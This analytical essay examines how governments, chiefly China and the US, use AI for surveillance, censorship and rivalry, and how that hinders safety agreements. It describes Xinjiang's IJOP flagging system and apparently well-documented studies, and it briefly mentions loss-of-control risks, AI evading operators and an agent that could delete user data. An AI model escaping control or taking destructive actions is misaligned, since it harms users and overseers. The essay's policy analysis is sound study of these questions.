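# AI as an Instrument of State Control and National Security, and What This Means for International Agreement on AI Safety

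## Three ways governments treat AI, and what agreement requires

International agreement on AI safety means governments settling on shared standards for building and using artificial intelligence (AI). These standards, or safety norms, can be as loose as a sentence in a communiqué or as strict as a treaty with inspectors. Agreement is hard partly because the same governments also use AI to police their own populations and to gain on their rivals. They can even disagree about what to call the subject. After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term in place of AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"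 in its list of results, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). When reporters asked about the mismatch, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that China respects the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI as a whole, so the name probably matters much less than differences over what AI is for and whom it endangers.

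### Dual-use technology, framing and securitization

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian uses and military or policing ones. Export law uses the term more narrowly, for goods that governments control for that reason. Face-matching software can unlock a phone, find a lost child in a railway station or pick a protester out of a crowd, all with nearly the same code. Chips that train a medical model can also train a targeting model. This makes AI hard to regulate by treaty. Negotiators cannot ban the technology for its dangerous uses without losing the useful ones, and an outsider who counts the chips in a building learns little about what they are used for.

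Because so much is unsettled, a lot depends on framing, or how people describe a technology. Framing determines which problem they think the technology poses and which responses seem reasonable. Officials will argue about error rates if they describe a face-matching system as a consumer product, and about export licences if they describe it as a weapon.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences in official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China. They moved a 15-word window along each text and recorded which words appeared near "safety" more often than chance would predict. The most strongly associated word was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones, and "stability" in the Chinese ones, where *anquan* means both safety and security. They conclude that the three governments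 use the same terms for different things, and that coordination fails because of this, not only because they are rivals. The first conclusion is plausible, but word counts are weak evidence for the second. The American count is also tiny. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, which is what a single use of the word would produce. Guo and Zhang also warn that policy texts describe an ideal that officials may not follow.

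Securitization, a concept that Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others of the "Copenhagen School" of security studies developed in the 1990s, means successfully framing an issue as a matter of survival. It has three elements: an existential threat to something people value, a sense of urgency, and a readiness to take exceptional measures that ordinary politics would not allow. An official who raises the alarm has only attempted securitization, which succeeds when an audience accepts the claim. Audiences can misjudge a threat in either direction, so their acceptance does not show that the danger is real.

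In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) applied the theory to 25 American texts by government bodies, scientific organisations and the press. They found two styles within the government. The 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Of the labels the researchers attached to passages in that report, 10.67% were for militarization and 3.34% for regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% were for militarization and 20.32% for regulation. They call the commission's style threat-based because it names an adversary and calls for extraordinary measures. They call the executive order's style risk-based because it treats the dangers as diffuse and calls for precaution. Some of the contrast may simply reflect the commission's national security remit,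 as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells partly accept.

Speakers also differ over whose survival is at stake. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scholars call this macrosecuritization, because the aim is to protect humanity rather than one nation. It can conflict with national securitization, since a government that fears for its nation will want the most powerful AI for its own army. But the two can also support the same policy. If the US government made AI companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese theft, its motive would be rivalry. The same security measures would also keep the weights from terrorists, which would benefit China too.

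### Control, competition and shared risk

Under the control framing, AI is a tool for monitoring, predicting and shaping the behaviour of a state's own population. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote an example from Project 2025, a policy agenda by American conservative think tanks. It urged the US government to stop aiding the Chinese Communist Party's "authoritarian approach to artificial intelligence".

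Governments that frame AI as a competition see it as a source of power over rival states, so they count a rival's gain as their own loss. At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump dismissed calls to regulate AI as a "globalist scheme" and promised that the United States would win superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*).

The shared-risk framing treats AI as a source of accidents, misuse or loss of control that could harm every country, whoever builds it. Four days after Trump's speech, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi told reporters that Xi and Trump had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026).

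If Wang's account is right, Trump argued for competition on the Tuesday and had endorsed the idea of shared risk by the Friday. This isn't very strange, since most governments hold more than one of these views, and different ministries may hold different ones.

Unlike the other two examples, the control example comes from an opponent. This is usually the case, because no government officially describes its AI policy as repression. Officials call it public security, stability or counter-terrorism, while mostly foreign governments, journalists and human rights groups call it control. These critics may well be right, but their claims alone are not proof.

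Writers on this subject often conflate four things that are worth separating: what a state does with AI, what it says about AI at home, what it says abroad, and what its rivals say about it. Purchase records, contracts and court files are evidence of what a state does, while speeches mostly are not. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), which seems at odds with a joint dialogue on risks. Chinese regulators write about stability for readers at home, while Wang, summing up the summit for the press, spoke of rejecting zero-sum games and said neither side should seek "unilateral absolute advantage".

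Governments' accounts of their rivals need the most care. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American wish for talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. The White House's claim that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence" is also one government's account of another, and the Chinese spokesperson did not confirm it. Even a false account can affect policy. If American officials believe that Chinese AI research mainly serves repression, they will hesitate to share safety techniques with Chinese laboratories.

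The difference between democracies and authoritarian states is a matter of degree. Countries vary in how freely people vote, how independent judges are and how freely the press can publish, and a country can do well on one of these and badly on another. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, scores each country out of 100 and uses conventional cutoffs to label it "free", "partly free" or "not free". In the cases that follow, a "democracy" is a state in which courts, legislators, journalists or voters have a realistic chance of forcing the government to disclose or stop a use of AI. In an "authoritarian state", they mostly have no such chance. China is close to the authoritarian end of this scale. The United States and the members of the European Union are nearer the democratic end, though not all equally near, and a country's position can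 change. The labels describe the checks on a government and don't indicate which technology it buys, so police in a democracy may run the same face-matching software as police in a dictatorship.

### Why rivals find restraint hard

Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold back from a risky use of AI or press ahead. Their choices depend on how they rank the four possible outcomes. Game theorists have names for two of the rankings. In the table, outcomes are scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

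| Outcome, from one state's side | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It presses ahead, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both press ahead | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival presses ahead | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state scores one point more by pressing ahead, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival presses ahead. Both states therefore press ahead and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Trust doesn't solve this, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by pressing ahead. Changing the scores helps, for example through a penalty for breaking the deal or the prospect of losing the next one.

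In the assurance game, the top two scores change places. Each state now does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so two suspicious governments can keep up a race that neither wants. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint then brings 1 + 3*p* points on average and pressing ahead brings 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Reassurance is therefore very valuable, because talks can end the race even if they change only expectations.

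A third idea, relative gains, connects the two games. A state cares about relative gains when it minds the gap between itself and a rival and not only its own gain. It may turn down a bargain that brings it 5 and the rival 8, although 5 is better than nothing. Now give this attitude to a state in the assurance game. Pressing ahead alone brings it 3 points and a lead of 2 over the rival; mutual restraint brings it 4 points and no lead. If it values each point of lead at more than half a point of its own, pressing ahead alone becomes its favourite outcome, and the assurance game has turned into a prisoner's dilemma. (Some mathematical models of AI races include a number for hostility of this kind.)

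One way framing could affect agreement is by changing how a government values its options. A government that adopts the competition framing values the lead more. One that accepts the shared-risk framing may see less value in pressing ahead alone, because its own accident would hurt it too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the scholar Nathan Sears, who argues from history that great powers put national power ahead of humanity's safety when fear for the nation dominates, and that this is the main reason earlier attempts to treat a danger as common to all humanity failed. These ideas are hard to apply because nobody can see how a government values its options. Analysts have to infer it from behaviour, and a race driven by greed looks the same from outside as one driven by mistrust.

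### A ladder of agreement

Agreements also differ in how much they ask of the states that make them. Four rungs cover most of the range.

1. A joint statement commits the parties to words. It is cheap, and the words can hide a disagreement. After the Beijing summit of May 2026 both governments claimed "stability", but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that they did not mean the same thing by it. The White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese list of September put "respect" in front of these, and Wang explained that respect includes respecting each country's choice of social system.
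2. A communication channel gives each side someone to call. The parties give up no capability, though they do have to answer, and to decide what is worth a call. The September 2026 summit produced a channel for AI incidents, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.
3. A binding rule is a legal obligation to do or not do something. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding rule without inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and went on to run a very large secret weapons programme.
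4. A verified rule adds ways for each party to check on the others. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases and watched the destruction of the missiles.

How strong an agreement needs to be depends on which game the states are in. In an assurance game, a statement or a communication channel may make a real difference, because each side mainly needs a reason to expect restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, these weaker measures change little, and the parties need verification and a penalty for whoever gets caught cheating. Some officials prefer weaker measures in either case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote, as Stan reported, that it must not "drift toward global governance", which seems to rule out the stronger forms of agreement.

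A stronger agreement is not always more useful. A crisis telephone line that somebody answers can be worth more than a binding rule against something no state wanted to do. States also don't have to start with weaker agreements and work up to stronger ones. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that governments first gave up biological weapons programmes on their own, for reasons of national security, and negotiated the convention afterwards. Stronger agreements do, however, require more precise definitions. Two governments can open a channel for "incidents" without defining the word, and even while calling the technology by different names. But inspectors need to know what they are looking for, and for a dual-use technology, negotiators would have to write criteria that a particular chip, model or building either meets or fails.

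## Facial recognition and political control in China

The Chinese Communist Party monitored people long before it had computers. Under Mao Zedong it used work units, household registration and secret personal files. These worked less well once the market reforms that began in 1979 let people change jobs and move around the country. From about 2000 the Ministry of Public Security linked police databases into a national network, and police forces later added cameras and facial recognition software. Outsiders know a fair amount about the results, mostly from purchase contracts, software code and a leaked list of detainees.

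### From the camera to the police visit

The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which police use in Xinjiang, a region in north-west China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. A state-owned military contractor supplies it, and officials connect to it through a phone app. The main account of how it works is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Human Rights Watch, a New York campaign group, obtained a copy of the app and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it.

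The platform depends on a very large number of records. Street cameras send it pictures, and "wifi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints, schools and gated housing estates report who has passed through. It also draws on records of electricity use, petrol station visits and parcel deliveries. Officials collect much of the information in person. Since 2014 the Xinjiang authorities have sent 200,000 of them to visit and monitor households, and the app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car colour and religious status.

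These records are of little use until somebody ties them to a person. Facial-recognition software does this by turning a face into a list of numbers and comparing it with lists made from stored photographs. Checking a traveller against his identity card is fairly easy because there is only one candidate, but identifying a stranger in a crowd is much harder. If the software confuses two different people once in a million comparisons, a search through 30 million people will return about 30 wrong names. Phone addresses, number plates and checkpoint records help to rule most of these out, and in Xinjiang the police link all of them to the person's national identity number.

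Much of the platform seems to run on simple rules, so "prediction" overstates what it does. One rule is to investigate the driver of a car if he or she is not its registered owner. The platform also flags people who use a phone registered to someone else, consume more electricity than "normal" or leave their registered area without permission. The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp, and prompts officers to look into the relatives of people who have obtained a new phone number. The central system may analyze the data in more sophisticated ways, but Human Rights Watch, which had no password and never connected to its servers, calls it "largely a black box".

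A flag can lead to an "investigative mission". The platform sends the person's details to an officer, who questions the person or their family, may search a phone, and then fills in a form that includes a judgement on whether the person is suspicious. Checkpoints receive warnings in real time, so police can stop flagged people on the road. Some of those flagged are barred from leaving their home area. Others end up under house arrest, in prison or in "political education" camps, which held up to a million people according to estimates cited by Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch's *Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, whom the platform had apparently flagged before officials evaluated them for detention.

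Chinese authorities say that they are fighting terrorism and that their systems identify terrorists precisely. Xinjiang has had terrorist attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, but most of the behaviour on the app's lists has no clear connection with terrorism. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch called predictive policing a "pseudoscientific fig leaf" for repression, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *China’s big data policing platform ‘arbitrarily’ targets Uygurs in Xinjiang*. Human Rights Watch campaigns against these policies, so its wording deserves some caution. The app's code is stronger evidence because the government's contractor wrote it, but it dates from November 2017 and the platform may have changed a lot since.

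The platform seemed to need little advanced AI. Its power came from linked records, a huge number of officials and the lack of any court that could throw out a detention. Without independent judges, a crude rule about electricity meters that would be a nuisance in a country with them can deprive people of their freedom.

### Unrest and police purchases

Xinjiang is the extreme case, and nobody can tell from a police app whether such systems prevent protests. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this across China as a whole. The economists suspected a loop in which AI helps an autocratic government stay in power and the government's purchases help AI firms improve.

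The study combined three sets of records. The first came from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and covered 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, sorted by prefecture, the level of government below the province. The second was almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Matching the sellers against a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms identified 28,023 contracts with the police and other public security bodies. In one of them, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The third was the firms' software registrations at the industry ministry, which showed what they produced before and after winning such contracts.

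Police bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, software purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters. A year after buying the software, police forces hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs.

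This pattern alone does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, because a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for police technology. The economists therefore used weather as an instrument, a variable that affects the suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. A thunderstorm may keep people off the streets, but it gives police no reason to order software. The economists combined 18 weather measures with each other and with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day. They then used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. Police purchases also rose after unrest that the weather helped to predict, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38.

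The larger figure is less reliable than it looks. Weather alone does not strongly predict unrest in these data, so the instrument depends heavily on events elsewhere in the country. The result also depends on how the data are randomly split. When Beraja and colleagues ran the procedure 100 times, the median estimate was 0.24, much closer to the estimate from the simple comparison. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, and 0.2 is probably the safer estimate of its size.

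Testing whether the purchases work is harder, because police buy the software where they expect trouble. Comparing well-equipped prefectures with others could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The economists instead studied conditions that tend to bring people onto the streets, and found that these led to less unrest where the police already owned more of the software. An increase of one standard deviation in software reduced the effect of these conditions on unrest by about a quarter, and software and cameras together reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference.

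A placebo test looked at purchases of facial recognition by hospitals, schools and public banks. If protests were simply rarer in well-run or technologically advanced places, these purchases should also appear to reduce unrest. Their estimated effect was about a fifth as large as that of police purchases, and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is decent evidence that police use matters, though the police result is not overwhelming either. In two of its four versions, it is significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. Police purchases are not random, even if the weather is, and a force that buys software may also start arresting organisers. Beraja and colleagues checked for differences in police hiring and in local leaders' career incentives, and neither explained the result, but they could not check everything else a worried local government might do.

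### What the police contracts did for the firms

In the other half of the loop, government contracts lead firms to develop more software. Beraja and colleagues call a contract "politically motivated" if a public security agency signed it in a prefecture that had above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of its first such contract, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Around five of the ten were for commercial customers. Firms that won these contracts had not been growing faster beforehand.

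Data may explain part of this. A firm that works for the police can get access to video from street cameras, and software trained on that video to follow a suspect can, with some changes, follow shoppers round a store. Contracts with hospitals or banks in the same kind of prefecture helped firms much less, a gap of almost ten products. But the gap shrinks to four, and is no longer statistically significant, after controlling for the size of the firm and the value of the contract. In the version that uses weather to predict unrest, a gap of about four remains significant. Beraja and colleagues object that contracts help firms partly by bringing in money, so controlling for the money removes part of the effect. That is fair, but it also means that some of the benefit may come from large orders, which any rich customer could place.

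Police contracts also came before exports. Firms with a politically motivated contract were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start selling abroad than firms whose first contract, in similar conditions, was with another part of government. Beraja and colleagues describe this as a tripling, because exporting is so rare: only about 1% of the firms with such contracts exported anything between 2014 and 2021. (The regression gives extra weight to firms with many subsidiaries, which may be why the increase is bigger than the base.)

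The economists infer a political motive from the timing, since no contract states one. They do not think that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation. Most of the new products were modest improvements. Because the economists studied only facial recognition, they cannot say whether police money drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

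### Buyers abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) compiled 1,636 deals in which firms from 36 countries sold surveillance AI, mainly facial recognition, to buyers in 136 countries between 2008 and 2021. They started from a bibliography by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, then searched company websites, press coverage and a commercial list of surveillance firms. Chinese firms made 250 of the deals and American firms 215. These figures count announced deals, each of which may cover a whole city's camera network or something much smaller, and the price is known for only about 5% of them.

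Because China exports many kinds of goods, the economists compared its surveillance AI with its other advanced exports. They used Polity, a standard rating of political systems, to separate buyers that were mature democracies from those that were autocracies or weak democracies. Compared with China's other advanced exports, its surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American surveillance AI did not show this pattern. Neither Chinese aid nor the decision by IBM, Microsoft and Google to restrict their own sales explained China's pattern.

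The raw averages show a much smaller gap. Countries in the second group signed an average of 2.2 deals with Chinese sellers over the whole period, against 1.6 for mature democracies. Mature democracies signed about twice as many deals with sellers from all countries, 18.2 against 8.5, presumably because they are richer. Both kinds of country commonly buy surveillance AI, and they differ more in whom they buy it from and when.

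The timing of the purchases is the most suggestive evidence. In autocracies and weak democracies, the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal was seven to ten percentage points higher in a year with one standard deviation more unrest. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. The economists found no such pattern in mature democracies, in purchases of other advanced Chinese goods, or in purchases of surveillance AI from the United States, but purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern.

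Elections became less free and fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but this does not show that China is exporting autocracy along with the cameras. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's decision to tighten its grip. A ruler determined to stay in office regardless of the voters will buy cameras and weapons and harass the opposition, and the cameras need not cause the rest. Similar governments that bought American surveillance AI during unrest saw a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is less certain. This counts against the idea that Chinese equipment is especially harmful.

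The most striking comparison, between surveillance imports and later democratization, is also the weakest. One of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If imports were unrelated to democratization, the first group would have at most one of the six transitions about 11% of the time. The work is also still provisional. Kao (2025) listed it that November as a working paper that the *American Economic Review* had invited the economists to resubmit. For now, the safest conclusion is that governments facing domestic unrest often turn to Chinese suppliers, but it is unclear whether the equipment keeps them in power.

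### Language models as censors

Both studies stop around the time language models, the technology behind chatbots, began to spread. Police who use facial recognition to find people can also use these models to help read what people write. The most detailed recent account is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. It draws on procurement documents, company filings, job advertisements and its own tests of Chinese models.

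Research has found that AI now carries out much of China's online censorship. It scans posts in bulk, marks likely violations and deletes banned material within seconds. More than 100 job advertisements show that companies still recruit human censors for the political and cultural judgement that software lacks, presumably including the ability to recognise veiled jokes about leaders.

Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring what appears on their services, which is expensive for small firms. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built censorship systems for themselves and sell them to smaller companies. The state has therefore created a market in which China's largest technology firms compete to make censorship cheaper. This resembles the loop in facial recognition, except that the buyers are private companies.

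The Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, models to track public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean across text, audio and video. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek's models and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this purpose, and that firms have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The state is paying for the work instead. Because the police need capabilities for which there is little market demand, the technology a government buys for control may not always turn into a commercial advantage.

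Language models have also reached the courts. The company iFlyTek sells systems based on them to the criminal justice system, and the government is pushing judges to use AI to draft paperwork and even to recommend judgments and sentences. Ryan and colleagues fear that this will make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a shift from removing unwelcome posts to shaping how people think. Fergus Ryan, the ASPI study's lead author, makes a similar case in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). This is plausible, since someone who asks a chatbot about a banned subject may get a smooth official answer and never notice that anything is missing. Using 200 politically sensitive images, Ryan and colleagues showed that Chinese models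 censor pictures as well as words. But they tested only the models' answers, and it is much harder to show that such answers change what users believe.

The ASPI study, which the Human Rights Foundation funded, has a point of view and ends with policy recommendations for democracies. Its documents are good evidence of what Chinese agencies and firms are buying and building, but weaker evidence of how well the products work. Suppliers tend to exaggerate in tenders, and the documents contain nothing comparable to the estimates for facial recognition and unrest. There is little doubt, though, that the party leadership is interested. On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet and embraced AI as a tool for doing so, according to the European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI*.

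### What this means for agreement

A government that gets political control from AI has a reason to keep that use out of any safety norm. If facial recognition makes protests even somewhat rarer, the Chinese leadership would give up something it values highly by accepting limits on the technology, and would get little in return. It might sign a vague statement about respecting rights, but a verified rule would require letting foreigners inspect police databases, which is hard to imagine. Other governments would probably resist limits too, because those that buy these systems would rather keep them, and the security services of democracies have their own surveillance programmes to protect.

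Leaving out domestic policing is therefore probably the easiest way to get China to sign an agreement on accidents or loss of control. Critics think this concedes too much. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, a commentary on ASPI's website, argues that the usual definitions of AI safety wrongly omit abuse by governments. The disagreement is partly about tactics. People who think a powerful AI system might escape human control will accept a narrow agreement that both sides can keep, while those who think the main danger is a permanent police state will see the same agreement as giving respectability to the government most likely to build one.

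Other governments have reason to fear China's progress even if they care little about Chinese protesters. If police contracts produce better commercial software and new exporters, repression at home makes China a stronger competitor, and foreign help for its AI industry may also help its police. The United States has already restricted exports to several of the firms involved. Cooperation on safety may also aid repression, because a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent can be retrained to stop it from discussing a massacre.

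These fears can go beyond the evidence, which links police contracts to innovation in only one branch of AI before 2021. Police cameras may have contributed very little to the strength of China's newest language models. However, even a modest link makes restraint less attractive to a government that cares about relative gains.

Trade rules might be easier to agree on than limits on what police do at home. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compare surveillance AI to pollution, because part of the harm, in lost liberties, falls on people outside the sale. They call for regulation that lets useful facial recognition spread without helping autocrats. The export study suggests existing controls on dual-use goods as one model. But China and the United States, the two largest sellers, together made only 28% of the recorded deals. Even if the two governments agreed on a rule and kept it, buyers could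 turn to firms in 34 other countries.

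## China's AI rules, where safety and security are one word

China has more detailed rules for AI than any other country. The agency responsible for most of them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also the country's main internet censor. It now oversees guidance on keeping AI under human control too. A foreign government that wants to discuss AI accidents with Beijing therefore has to work out which Chinese "safety" rules cover them.

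The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) explains that in AI policy it can refer to catastrophic accidents, a model's cybersecurity or control of politically sensitive content. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't make the meaning clear, but official translators have to pick one. The English text of the *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, uses "safety" in its title and "security" in the opening lines of its chapter on principles. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places.

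Using one word for safety and security is weak evidence that people confuse the two. German also has one word for both, *Sicherheit*, and nobody concludes that German engineers cannot tell them apart. English speakers can blur the two as well. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) treated the change as a possible narrowing of focus. The ambiguity matters more in China because the same officials handle both safety and security. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sits directly under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025).

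### One chatbot's route to the public

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must comply with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two most important articles. Under Article 17, the company must pass a security assessment and register the model before release if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could. Article 4 sets the test, requiring the chatbot to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect individual rights, deal fairly in business, and be adequately transparent and reliable.

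Engineers need more specific criteria than "core socialist values" to test a model. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, provides them. The standard, which is officially only a recommendation, covers 31 categories of risk. TC260's February 2024 version of the requirements also had 31, divided as follows.

| Group | Categories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
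| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets |
| Infringement of individual rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate medical information |

Under the 2024 version, the company, or a testing firm it hires, puts together at least 2,000 questions covering all the categories, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Other questions test refusals, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to refuse all questions about China. The company then files its results with the provincial office of the CAC, whose staff can question the model themselves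 before the application goes to Beijing.

By this count, about a quarter of the assessment concerns politics, and less if terrorism and obscenity don't count as political. Most of the rest is consumer protection and privacy, which a European regulator would find familiar. None of the 31 categories covers whether the model could help somebody build a weapon or whether it might evade its operators. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that the rules as a whole mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems.

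The count probably understates the importance of political control, though. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), control of politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, while privacy, discrimination and jobs have mattered less. Chinese companies are likely to give a politically unacceptable answer about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre more weight than its place as one category in 31 suggests.

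Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible notice and with hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. These labels help people spot a faked video of a relative asking for money, and help the authorities trace a faked video of a party leader.

Filing applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory can keep a very capable model in-house without filing it. This is a large gap if the worry is loss of control, since a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Measures issued in April 2026 may partly fill the gap. Ten government bodies led by the industry ministry told companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects in advance, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety.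 China also introduced rules for companion chatbots, which took effect in mid-July and address emotional dependence, a harm that has little to do with censorship or catastrophe.

### Loss of control enters the guidance

Chinese policy has addressed dangerous AI capabilities mostly through a non-binding document, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* found that it gave "substantial treatment" to frontier risks, meaning those from the most capable models. Version 2.0 followed a year later and covers risks ranging from carbon emissions to AI self-awareness, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

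Sheehan and Singer describe what was new in version 2.0. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to leave such sensitive material out of their training data. It recommended "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control. It also proposed grading each AI system by how intelligent it is, what it is for and how widely people use it.

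According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-affiliated research centre, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. This grouping makes more sense from the party's side than it does to many Western readers. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI outside human control would also be outside the party's control. A government that values political control very highly therefore has its own reason to fear losing control of an AI, and it can share that fear with a democracy without becoming more liberal.

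TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) goes further. Its preface describes AI moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and cyberattacks becoming more automated. TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether it will advance beyond what humans can foresee and control. A new appendix covers agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. But the introduction to the framework's principles still makes innovation the top priority.

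Regulators already had some experience with agents. Early in 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source agent. China's computer emergency response centre warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or production data, and regulators restricted it in government agencies and state-owned enterprises, citing data security. Zhang and colleagues treat the episode as a small, real case of an AI doing something its user didn't intend. The word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, covers both that kind of error and the regulators' concern about data.

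The guidance could become binding quickly. Within four months of publishing version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards it would need, and the labelling standards were in force within a month of version 2.0's release. In 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai laboratory, chairs the group and that one of the deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The group therefore includes people who write frontier standards as well as people who supply the police with technology.

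It is less clear how far China's leaders share this concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In July 2026 Xi Jinping specifically mentioned loss of control over AI, apparently for the first time. But contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, hosted at Stanford University, doubted that this showed concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match its designers' intentions. Chinese leaders had talked about "controllable" AI for years, and Sheehan thought they had mainly meant national control over the technology.

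### Counting words in three sets of rules

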